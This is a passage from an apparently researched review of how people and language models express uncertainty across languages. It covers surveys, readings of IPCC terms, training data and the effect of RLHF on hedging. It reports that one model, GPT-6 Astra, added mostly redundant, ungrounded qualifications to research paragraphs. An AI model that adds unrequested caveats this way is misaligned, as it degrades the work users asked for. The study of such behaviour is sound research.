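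But his conclusion goes further than his evidence. Senft himself thought that most everyday statements were probably true, and Trobrianders object when they aren't. In an argument he recorded among boys aged six to nine about a fight on the beach, two of them accuse each other of lying. The Trobrianders therefore don't fit Prince's description of a community without the maxim of quality, which would have no notion of truth or lies and where nobody could learn anything from what other people told them.

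A plain statement seems to commit an English speaker more than a Kilivila speaker. English listeners generally expect speakers to hedge when they have doubts, so they assume that a speaker vouches for a plain statement. According to Senft, a Kilivila speaker has to add something to a plain statement to vouch for it. A word-for-word translation into English could therefore make a Trobriander sound more certain than he meant to. But Senft gives no counts of how often people vouch for what they say, and *biga sopa* serves mainly to avoid conflict, so his account is weak evidence of how Trobrianders handle questions that they can't answer.

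### Directions to places that don't exist

The Malagasy villagers and the Zinacantec flower sellers held back information they had, while other people answer without having any. Haviland mentions the old jokes about people who give directions that lead nowhere, and suggests that these people put quantity before quality, trying to give a full answer without the evidence for it.

Peter Collett and G. O'Shea tested this in a field experiment published in 1976, the same year as Keenan's paper. They asked passers-by in Iran and England the way to places that did not exist. Later summaries report that Iranians were more willing than English people to give directions to these places, but not how much more willing. A few street encounters also can't establish a national habit.

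People outside Iran also give directions to places that don't exist. Newsday's *At the mall, lots of pranks in store* describes a prank in which its writers asked ten people at a local mall the way to shops with invented names, such as The Sock Palace and The Spaghetti Place. Six gave directions. Ten people are too few to estimate how common this is among Americans. The writers thought that people had a similar shop in mind, which would make the false directions an honest mistake. The same could be true of some passers-by in Iran, especially if the invented place sounded like a real one.

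If a passer-by does realise that she doesn't know, she may have several reasons for not saying so:

- **Helpfulness.** She wants to do something for the stranger, and any answer feels kinder than none. If this is her reason, she should be just as happy to take him to somebody who knows the way.
- **Face.** She is embarrassed to seem ignorant, or to turn a stranger away. An easy way out, such as "you may not know this one", should then make her more likely to admit it.
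- **Status.** She thinks that someone in her position ought to know. A taxi driver should feel this more than a tourist does.

Guarding information, as in Madagascar, is a poor explanation here because it would lead people to say too little rather than invent a route. Custom may also matter, apart from all these motives. *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* treats social conformity as a principle separate from politeness, and a passer-by might answer simply because people there always answer strangers. Counting false directions can't separate these motives, but varying how the stranger asks and whom they ask might.

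### Survey evidence

Surveys reach more people than street experiments and remove most of the social pressure of being asked face to face. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* surveyed 600 people each in China, India and Sweden on six difficult questions, such as whether the polar ice will melt within 500 years and whether there is a safe way to store nuclear waste. Participants could answer "yes", "no", "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows" or "nobody can answer that question". On all six questions, Swedes were more likely than Chinese or Indian participants to say that nobody could answer. Swedes were also less confident in their choices on every question except the one about nuclear waste.

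These results show what people think can be known, not whether they admit their own ignorance. The analysis grouped "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows" with "yes" and "no", because all three imply that the question has an answer. Someone who admitted ignorance in this way on all six questions would therefore count the same as someone who claimed to know all six answers.

The samples differed in more than nationality. The Swedes had volunteered for psychological research, the Chinese participants came through a marketing firm, and the Indians came from an online work platform and answered in English. Women made up nearly three-quarters of the Swedish sample but less than a fifth of the Indian one. The researchers took four of the six questions from earlier studies in which Swedes had rated them hard to answer, which could have exaggerated the difference. That choice of questions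 can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also appeared on the other two.

The researchers suggested, but did not test, several causes, including a stronger belief in what people can achieve together, more authoritarian schooling and concern for face. Concern for face seems the least likely because the survey was anonymous and online, although people may carry habits over from conversation.

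Like Collett and O'Shea's study, *Bullshitters* (John Jerrim, Phil Parker and Nikki Shure, 2019) relied on questions about things that don't exist, but these questions were on paper. It used answers from more than 40,000 fifteen-year-olds in nine English-speaking countries, who had rated how well they knew a list of mathematical concepts. Three of the concepts, "proper numbers", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fractions", were made up. Students in Canada and the United States claimed the most knowledge of them, and students in Ireland and Scotland were among those who claimed the least. Boys claimed more than girls. The countries differed even though they largely share a language, so "English speakers" may be too broad a group to have a single norm for admitting ignorance. As at the mall, some of the claims may have been honest mistakes, since "proper numbers" sounds a lot like "proper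 fractions".

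## The same uncertainty words in different languages

Students in Canada and Ireland differ in how readily they claim to know things, even though they share a language. Across languages, people may differ in how often they hedge and in what probability they take a given hedge to express. One can differ without the other. For example, German writers could hedge half as often as English writers even if German readers took *wahrscheinlich* to express the same probability as English readers take "probably" to express.

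### How often writers hedge

Rathi and colleagues, citing linguistic research by Itani, Kranich, Yang and others, report that English and French speakers mostly choose moderate markers such as "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers use "I think" and "maybe" as a baseline, and German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners. Rathi and colleagues call these differences robust across speakers and subjects.

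The support for German and Mandarin is thin. Rathi and colleagues cite three studies. In one of them, *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, Doupnik and Richter asked accountants what percentages they attached to certain terms, which can't show how often Germans use those terms.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) describes several comparisons of academic writing that further complicate the pattern. Yu and Wen found more hedging in German articles on applied linguistics than in Chinese ones, although the usual summary groups the two languages together. Loi and colleagues found more hedges in English than in Malay writing about education, and Mur-Dueñas found more in English than in Spanish articles on business management. Demir compared articles on English teaching by Turkish and native English speakers and found few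 differences overall. Thelwall gives the direction of these results but not their size.

Yu and Wen's result may be compatible with the usual summary. Writers could hedge more in German than in Chinese but still less than in English, and a writer who uses many strengtheners can also use many hedges.

Genre could also produce such conflicts. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, judge whether articles in eight journals used hedges. In most fields nearly all of them did, but hedges were less common in *Electronics* and *Fractal and Fractional*, perhaps because mathematical results don't need them. Comparing German linguists with Chinese engineers would probably reveal a difference that had little to do with either language. The date of the texts also matters. Yao and colleagues counted hedging words in 2,652 articles that *Science* published between 1997 and 2021, and found that these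 words became rarer.

The Turkish authors Demir studied were writing in English, so their articles are little evidence of how Turks hedge in Turkish. They used more verbs like "could" than the native English speakers, who used more verbs like "believe" and a wider range of hedges overall. Serbian tourism researchers also used a narrower range than native English speakers. People writing in a second language may rely on the few hedges they learned in class, and editors may push them towards English habits.

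Counting hedges in two languages also requires a word list for each, and a longer list will produce a higher count. These problems make rankings of whole languages unreliable. A language model learns from forums, news and fiction as well as journals, so a finding about academic German is weak evidence about the German in its training data.

### How accountants read "virtually certain"

International accounting standards use terms such as "probable" and "remote", so they work as a common standard only if accountants everywhere interpret those terms the same way. Doupnik and Richter tested whether accountants in the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland do. The Americans gave a percentage for each English term. Among the German speakers, 109 gave percentages for German translations, 62 gave them for the English originals, and some did both.

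This design separates culture from translation. If Americans and German speakers read the same English term differently, translation can't be the reason. If German speakers read an English term and its German equivalent differently, the translation has changed the meaning.

Both effects occurred with "virtually certain". On average, the Americans took the English phrase to mean 91.75%, and the German speakers took it to mean 86.24%. But the German speakers took the translation, *so gut wie sicher*, to mean 91.87%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so comparing only Americans reading English with German speakers reading German would have shown almost no difference.

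The Americans and the German speakers read nine of the 16 English terms differently, which Doupnik and Richter attribute to culture. Reading a foreign language might also make people avoid the ends of the scale. When Doupnik and Richter compared 31 accountants' readings in both languages, eight pairs of terms differed reliably, and the German term got the more extreme percentage in all eight. But avoiding the ends of the scale can't explain every difference, because the German speakers put "not probable" further from the middle than the Americans did, at a lower percentage.

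Germans, Austrians and Swiss hardly differed, so language seems to have mattered more than nationality, although only eight participants were Austrian. Individuals differed much more than groups did. For terms that the Americans placed above 50%, the Americans' answers had an average standard deviation of about 14 points, more than twice the gap between Americans and German speakers on "virtually certain". "Probable" and "likely" were placed almost equally, at about 71%.

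### How the public reads the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, officially defines probability phrases such as "very likely" (above 90%) and "unlikely" (below 33%). Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked 110 students in London and 84 in Jinan, China, what probability they thought an expert meant by each phrase. The Chinese students saw the phrases from the IPCC's own Chinese report.

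One of those phrases was the report's mistranslation of "unlikely". The phrase literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation for the rest of their analysis.

The Chinese students' median reading was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". Their readings of all the phrases except "as likely as not" were on average about 20 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 32 for the British students. The Chinese students also disagreed more among themselves. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students put all seven phrases in the order the IPCC intended.

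A second study, with 80 people in a London park and 105 in a park in Jinan, produced the same Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely". But this time the British participants placed "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" closer to the middle than the Chinese participants did. One British participant was overheard choosing a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

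Doupnik and Richter could separate the effect of culture from the effect of translation, but Harris and colleagues couldn't, because they didn't have Chinese participants rate the English phrases. The participants might have read a different Chinese word for "likely" as a higher probability.

Budescu and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2014, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. As Budescu (2016) recounts in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so the Chinese readings look like a strong case of a general pattern. Careless answers may account for part of this pattern, since someone who misreads a phrase meaning "above 90%" has much more room to guess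 too low than too high.

Some participants, chosen at random, saw the numerical range next to each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their readings were closer to the official meanings and more alike across languages. Much of the difference between languages therefore seems to come from the words, and a model could reduce that difference by adding a number.

### Habit and politeness

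Frequent use can weaken a hedge as a sign of doubt. Suppose speakers in one community make 100 claims and privately doubt 20 of them. They say "I think" before 18 of the doubtful claims and 8 of the other 80. A listener who hears "I think" can infer a 69% chance that the speaker has doubts (18 out of 26). That chance would be lower in a second community whose speakers had the same doubts but also said "I think" before more of the claims they didn't doubt.

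In the second community, "I think" is also good manners, so speakers add it to 64 of the claims they don't doubt. The chance that a speaker doubts a hedged claim is now only 22% (18 out of 82), barely above the 20% the listener would have assumed without the hedge. The listener learns little from the hedge because speakers also attach it to claims they are sure of. Hedges would still be informative in a community that hedged often because it had many doubts.

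Consistent with this, Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard a Japanese hedge than its English translation when deciding whether to rely on an answer.

Earlier research that Harris and colleagues review found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is very bad. One explanation is that they allow for tact. For example, a doctor who says that a lump is "possibly" cancer may be softening the news.

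Probability words also direct attention. Teigen (2025) described a lottery with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked people to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win…". Most wrote $1,000, and most gave the same answer when "almost impossible" replaced "possible". The chance of winning $1,000 was the same, but "possible" encourages a player and "almost impossible" discourages her. A percentage can't capture that difference, so speakers of two languages could assign the same percentages to their probability words and still use them for different purposes.

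### One word, two readerships

Suppose a model puts an uncertainty word before a set of answers, 70% of which are right. If one group of readers takes the word to mean 70% and another takes it to mean 60%, the model is calibrated for the first group but underconfident by 10 points for the second, although its answers and wording are the same.

Making the model more accurate wouldn't help the second readership, who take the word to mean 60%. If 80% of the answers were right and the word stayed the same, the gap would grow to 20 points. The model would have to use a stronger word for these readers, or use this one only for answers that are right 60% of the time.

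Averages can also hide disagreement among readers. If half of the first group read the word as 90% and the other half as 50%, their average is still 70%, but the model is miscalibrated by 20 points for every reader.

### The numbers models give

Language models associate these words with particular probabilities, which researchers can measure by asking for a percentage. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that such words had very little influence on older models like GPT-2 without extra training, so asking those models for a percentage would have been pointless.

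*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 newer models what probability each of 11 English expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading here because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%, and the models' answer matches the second group.

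The models also interpreted "likely" and "unlikely" more symmetrically than people did. The average readings of the two words added up to only 85% in the human studies, but to about 96% for the models. The American accountants' readings added up to 98%, so on this measure the models were closer to the accountants than to the people in the other studies. This doesn't show that the models learned the words from accountants, since the prompt also explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant.

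Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used whole sentences instead of single words. They paid people to rate the confidence of hedged answers from 0 to 100 and asked models to do the same. GPT-5's typical (root-mean-square) error was about 13.5 points, while a much smaller model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7. The researchers had first discarded ratings far from the average, leaving 12,762 out of 50,000, so a model that matches these scores is matching a consensus that leaves out much of the human disagreement.

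A model may also interpret a word differently from how it uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated 13 models' confidence in their statements by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the first. They then calculated the average confidence behind each uncertainty marker. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same test, but by 0.26 on other tests. The word in the 70/60 example might therefore correspond to 70% accuracy in geography and a different accuracy in medicine.

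In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them choose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when they saw the same forecast again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Most of the models were small, though one was GPT-5.4.

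Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) make the most direct comparison between languages in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They tested 17 expressions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, and on ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, in Chinese. The human readings came from a survey of 123 people recruited through social media. In English, GPT-4's readings differed reliably from people's on 12 of the 17 expressions. Its median for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from theirs, in line with the 80% for chatbots and 65% for people reported in USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026).

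Tang and colleagues describe the overall effect of switching the GPT models to Chinese as minor. The median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both models. The median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4, but this may be a translation problem. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", and to suspect that something is true is to think it fairly likely.

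ERNIE-4 interpreted several uncertainty expressions differently from the two GPT models even when all three answered in Chinese, so the language of the conversation doesn't by itself determine how a model interprets them. ERNIE-4's Chinese training text may explain the difference, but the model also had different developers and a different training process.

Tang and colleagues had no survey of Chinese readers, so they compared ERNIE's answers with the same 123 people. A model that gave Chinese words the same probabilities as people in Jinan do could therefore look misaligned on this test. If those readers are typical, a model that gave Chinese words the probabilities of their English equivalents would also sound less certain to them than intended. For example, it might use the Chinese for "very likely" to express 90%, and they would take it to mean 70%.

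## Uncertainty words in training text and in model prose

People hedge differently in news reports, novels and forum posts, and language models are trained on all of these. The simplest explanation of how a model hedges is that it copies its training text, but that alone doesn't explain whose way of hedging it learns.

Ulmer and colleagues counted markers and percentages in 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 scientific papers and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. The most frequent markers and percentages differed by type of text. News articles had exceptionally many uses of 100%, often from people telling a reporter they were absolutely certain. Books and Reddit comments used 50% much more often than scientific papers did.

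The same figure can also express either doubt or certainty. For *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in question-and-answer posts. In 22 of them the writer expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and in only three was the writer completely certain. Zhou and colleagues also searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found that 50%, 95% and 100% were far more common than other percentages. Some of these uses have nothing to do with how sure the writer is, such as "100% organic" food, 95% confidence intervals, and web page widths set to 100%. When a model outputs "I'm 95% sure", it may partly be repeating a figure that was common in its training text.

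### Markers in fine-tuning examples

Ulmer and colleagues also took 10,000 examples from each of four public fine-tuning datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in all of them except Tülu 3. In all of them except Aya, though, the researchers classed most of the markers, such as "can" and "arguably", as neutral or ambiguous.

This result depends heavily on the word list, which weakens it as evidence that fine-tuning examples teach models to sound sure. The strengtheners include "will", "should", "must", "fact" and "in conclusion". Fine-tuning examples contain a lot of advice, and the "should" in "you should soak the beans overnight" would count as a strengthener even though the writer isn't claiming to be certain of anything. The strengtheners also include "I believe", which Zhou and colleagues treat as a hedge. The hedges include "kind of", which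 also appears in "a kind of bird", and "may", which the program could confuse with the month because it ignored capital letters.

Aya is multilingual, but the list has only English markers, so the counts don't measure whether Aya's examples in other languages follow those languages' norms.

### Do models use the same markers as people?

To see whether models' answers resemble human text, Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 questions in each of several subjects. They then compared how often the most common markers appeared in the answers and in the human texts, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Take any two markers, such as "might" and "perhaps". If the same one is more common in both the human text and the answers, the pair agrees, and otherwise it disagrees. Leaving ties aside:

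τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For markers, tau was between 0.33 and 0.53, so about 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For percentages, tau was between 0.06 and 0.47, or 53% to 74% of pairs.

Models tend to favour the same markers as people, but this is only suggestive evidence that they learned the preference from texts like these. The developers don't publish their training data, and Ulmer and colleagues note that they can't be sure any of these texts were in it. A positive correlation would also be unsurprising whatever the models were trained on, because "might" is more common than "presumably" in most kinds of English. And a ranking of markers by frequency doesn't show how often someone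 hedges, since two writers could have the same ranking even if one hedged 80% of her claims and the other 10%.

A stronger test would be to train copies of one model on different texts and see whether their hedging followed the difference.

### Confident questions and hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues had earlier proposed a more specific link between training text and behaviour. They gave models trivia questions along with the opening words of an answer and let the models finish. Confident openings made the answers worse. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedges such as "Maybe it's" and 40% of the time after strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's". After "We realize it's", it got only 14% of capital cities right, although many other openings produced perfect scores on the same questions.

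They looked for an explanation in the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. These are the numbers of phrases per million words:

| | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty phrases | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" alone | 245 | 69 |
| Uncertainty phrases | 222 | 436 |
| "I think" alone | 162 | 303 |

On these forums, certainty phrases are more common in questions and uncertainty phrases in answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may mimic this pattern. If so, the phrase "I'm certain it's" might lead a model to continue as though someone were describing a problem, which would make a correct answer less likely.

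But the difference in certainty phrases comes almost entirely from "I know". Without it, the count is about 34 in questions and 35 in answers. People asking for help presumably write things like "I know how to open the file, but…", and that use is poor evidence of what a model learns from "I'm certain it's". The result for hedges is more robust, since answers still contain more than twice as many hedges as questions do when "I think" is left out.

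Many of these phrases didn't express confidence or doubt. In 34 of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, the writer was admitting ignorance or signalling that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In 25 of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, the writer was politely giving an instruction or correction. A model that copied forum answers could therefore learn to use hedges for politeness, unless later training on raters' preferences changed this.

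The experiment tested how models respond to markers written by someone else, which may not match when they hedge unprompted. The effect was also smaller in a newer model. On one set of trivia questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 47% after hedges and 39% after boosters, while GPT-4 scored 82% and 79%.

### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

Some developers do publish their training data, which allows a more direct test. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, worked mainly with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. They had a model answer a question and then give a probability that its answer was right. They searched the training data for ten examples worded like the question and answer, and ten worded like the request for a probability and the model's reply.

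To estimate an example's influence, they calculated how the model would change if trained on that example and how it would change if trained on its own stated confidence. The more alike the two changes were, the more influence they attributed to the example. They then compared each example about the question with each example about confidence.

In the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters, examples about the question had more influence than general text about confidence only 0.78 times as often as they had less. The ratio was 1.42 for a smaller OLMo 2 model and 1.16 for an older OLMo model. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

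The differences are modest. The three ratios mean that examples about the question won about 44%, 59% and 54% of the comparisons. The search also relied on shared words, so it could miss relevant examples that used different words. The researchers did not record who had written the influential examples. If they labelled each one by its writer's country or profession, the same method could address whose habits a model had learned.

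### Performed hesitancy

A model that averaged the habits of several human groups might match none of them, but it couldn't hedge more than every one of them. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, found one kind of hedging that models used more than either human group in the study.

Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by models. The experts' essays came mostly from outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and the non-experts' from *Real Life* magazine and the blogging site Medium. Bakhshi chose human essays only from before November 2022 to keep out AI-assisted writing. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the model essays, on questions drawn from the experts' topics.

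A language model then labelled two kinds of marker in each sentence. "Genuine" markers show how strongly a claim is meant or what evidence supports it, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond". They include strengtheners such as "certainly" as well as hedges. "Performed" markers sound cautious but give no reason for doubt. Some call a subject complex ("deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers"), and others mention a condition without specifying it ("From a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible").

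| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

The models used genuine markers at a rate between those of the experts and the non-experts, but they used performed markers about twice as often as either group. They also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 8% for the non-experts and 3% for the experts.

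Bakhshi also combined the counts into two scores, which are less informative than the counts themselves. The first, form-meaning divergence, multiplies rhetorical devices (such as three parallel phrases in a row) per sentence by performed markers per sentence, then divides by one plus the genuine markers per sentence. It is high when a text is both ornate and full of performed hesitancy, and it averaged 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for models. The second divides genuine markers per sentence by one plus the performed markers per sentence. Performed markers are so rare that the divisor stays close to one, so this score mostly repeats the genuine count.

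Performed hesitancy could be the norm of some human group that Bakhshi didn't sample. Magazine editors may cut phrases like "no easy answers", while students, consultants and press officers might use them freely. The prompt could also be a source, since it included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers didn't have. Bakhshi thinks these instructions probably reduced performed hesitancy, but they could also have encouraged it, because "it depends on how one defines causation" is an easy way to appear to comply. Bakhshi also didn't formally check the labels against human judgments. The result counts against the idea that models write like an average of these experts and non-experts, but the models could still be imitating other people.

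Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models and concluded that the pattern comes from language models in general. But the study had only 12 to 31 essays per model, so it could easily have missed real differences. A later study with a different task found large differences. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers that predated ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They counted "ungrounded" qualifications, meaning limits or doubts with no support in the material the model was given.

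In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 for the older GPT-4o, 0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. The original paragraphs also scored 0.04, which is low partly because the check compared them with themselves. Two PhD students judged 60 of the added qualifications, mostly GPT-6 Astra's, against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

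None of the models added such qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph. GPT-6 Astra added most of them again when asked for scientific accuracy, even when the request didn't mention reviewers. The developers presumably train on much of the same public text, so differences this large are hard to explain by that text alone. Liao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of training was responsible.

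Models sometimes hedge less than people do. In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), human facilitators used hedging words at a somewhat higher rate than a Llama model did. Whether models hedge too much or too little by human standards seems to depend on the task, the model and the kind of hedge.

### The language and country mix of training text

Most training text whose language is known is in English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite shares of about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports a much lower share for the web itself, with English making up nearly half of a typical month's pages in Common Crawl, the web archive behind much training data. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media, where people may express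 doubt less formally than on public web pages.

Many developers don't disclose the mix of languages in their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates it by having base models generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each. For Llama 2, whose mix is public, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the real one, with a tau of about 0.8. By this estimate, widely used open models were trained on a much larger share of English than Common Crawl contains.

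Nayeem and Rafiei searched the models' training data for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as spellings in "-ize" and "-ise". American forms were more common in all six collections of pretraining text and in all 21 public datasets used for later training. Across those 21 datasets, 76% of the 28.9 million matches were American, and the share was about 80% in the preference data.

This makes American habits of hedging a reasonable first guess for what a model learns, but the evidence is indirect. "Color" and "colour" mean the same thing, so a writer's choice between them mainly reflects which spelling she learned, whereas adding "I think" can change her claim. An Indian engineer may use American spelling without hedging like an American. Some of the later training data also came from other models. English speakers also differ among themselves, as the Canadian and Irish students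 did when rating their knowledge of made-up mathematics.

A model trained on text that is 90% English can still learn one way of expressing uncertainty in Japanese and another in English, just as it learns two grammars, so its Japanese won't necessarily be 90% English in manner. The imbalance makes it more plausible that English habits carry over, especially into languages with little training text, but only comparing the model's answers in both languages can show whether they do.

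The strength of claims also varies by subject. In the journal articles Thelwall examined, claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, and strengtheners were more common where hedges were rarer. A model could therefore learn different habits from two collections with the same proportions of American and British English if one contained more mathematics and the other more sociology.

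## How preference data came to penalise hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. They found that base models used more hedges than strengtheners, while models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges, so a model's hedging does not come only from its pretraining text. The researchers traced the change to preference data and concluded that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty, though their evidence for this bias is weaker than their evidence for the change.

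### Before and after RLHF

The models answered 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to explain their reasoning or say how certain they were. Three models from the GPT-3 family represented the stages of training: davinci was a base model, text-davinci-002 had also been fine-tuned on examples, and text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF. The first two favoured hedges and the third favoured strengtheners, so the switch seems to have come with RLHF, if OpenAI changed nothing else important between the last two models. The LLaMA 2 chat models had gone through both fine-tuning on examples and RLHF, so their results can't show which one was responsible.

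RLHF doesn't always have this effect. Of nine publicly available models, six used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, but Claude Instant and the smallest LLaMA 2 chat model used more hedges. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning or a level of certainty, about 95% of answers were plain statements.

### The scores of an open reward model

To see why RLHF might discourage hedging, Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

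The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into predictions of what a rater would choose:

| Comparison | Score gap | Chance that a rater picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or hedged | 5.89 | 99.7% |
| Plain or strengthened | 3.21 | 96% |
| Strengthened or hedged | 2.68 | 94% |

Suppose a model hedges nine answers in ten before RLHF, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point has a weight (β) of 1. In the ideal solution, training divides the 9-to-1 odds of hedging by exp(5.89), which is about 361. The model would then hedge about 2% of its answers.

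The size of the gap is doubtful, though, because the openings stopped before naming a city. Raters normally judge finished answers, so the reward model had probably seen few examples like these. As *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, standard reward models produce a single score, with no measure of the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. A score of −1.86 for half a sentence therefore looks as reliable as a score for a complete answer.

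### Hedges in chosen and rejected texts

The researchers then counted markers in four datasets used to train this reward model:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Texts with a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

They had expected raters to favour strengtheners, but strengtheners appeared slightly more often in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

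The data show no preference for certainty. Hedges and strengtheners did equally badly against plain texts, which could reflect a mild dislike of markers in general. The best evidence of a bias against doubt in particular is that hedges lost to strengtheners, which a general dislike of markers wouldn't explain.

The effect is small. If a 9% difference means that plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons with hedged ones, the corresponding score gap is only 0.18, about a thirtieth of the gap between the reward model's scores. With β at 1, a gap of 0.18 would reduce the hypothetical model's hedging from 90% of answers to 88%. With β at 0.1, the model would still hedge 60%. The unfinished answers may have exaggerated the reward model's bias. The dataset figures may also understate the raters' preference, because a long text can win or lose for many reasons unrelated to one hedge.

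A reward model can also learn to prefer hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the chosen answers contained more hedges. On other pairs, its preferences correlated with the difference in hedging at 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the original reward model. Although the chosen answers were also longer and used more exclamation marks, the result suggests that reward models don't inherently penalise hedging.

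### Do raters dislike doubt?

Raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were more often wrong. In the multiple-choice test, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges only 32%. If raters ignored wording, always picked a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise chose at random, strengthened answers would win 60.5% of comparisons with hedged answers and lose 39.5%. This 21-point gap is much larger than the 8% in the preference data, so raters who ignored wording could produce the smaller gap even if they missed most of the errors.

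This calculation probably overstates the effect of accuracy. Models may hedge more on hard questions, but raters compare two answers to the same question, so the difference in accuracy between hedged and unhedged answers is smaller. Still, the counts don't show whether raters dislike doubt or mistakes.

The datasets also contain more than human judgments of factual answers. One is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so models presumably produced some of its texts or rankings. Another contains summaries, where a hedge may reflect the original writer's doubts. Pooling the four datasets hides any differences between their groups of raters.

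Other evidence suggests that people don't dislike every kind of uncertainty. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared the preferences of people and three AI judges. A focus on concrete structures and measurable processes "rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty" made people less likely to choose an answer, but made all three judges more likely to. This feature concerns an answer's general approach more than words like "maybe", so people could like answers that embrace uncertainty and still dislike "I'm not sure".

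A reward model can learn to penalise honest doubt even if no rater objects to it. Reward models often can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so if hedged answers tend to be wrong, the model can use a hedge as a sign of error. Researchers could test whether raters do object by asking them to compare the same answer with and without a hedge.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

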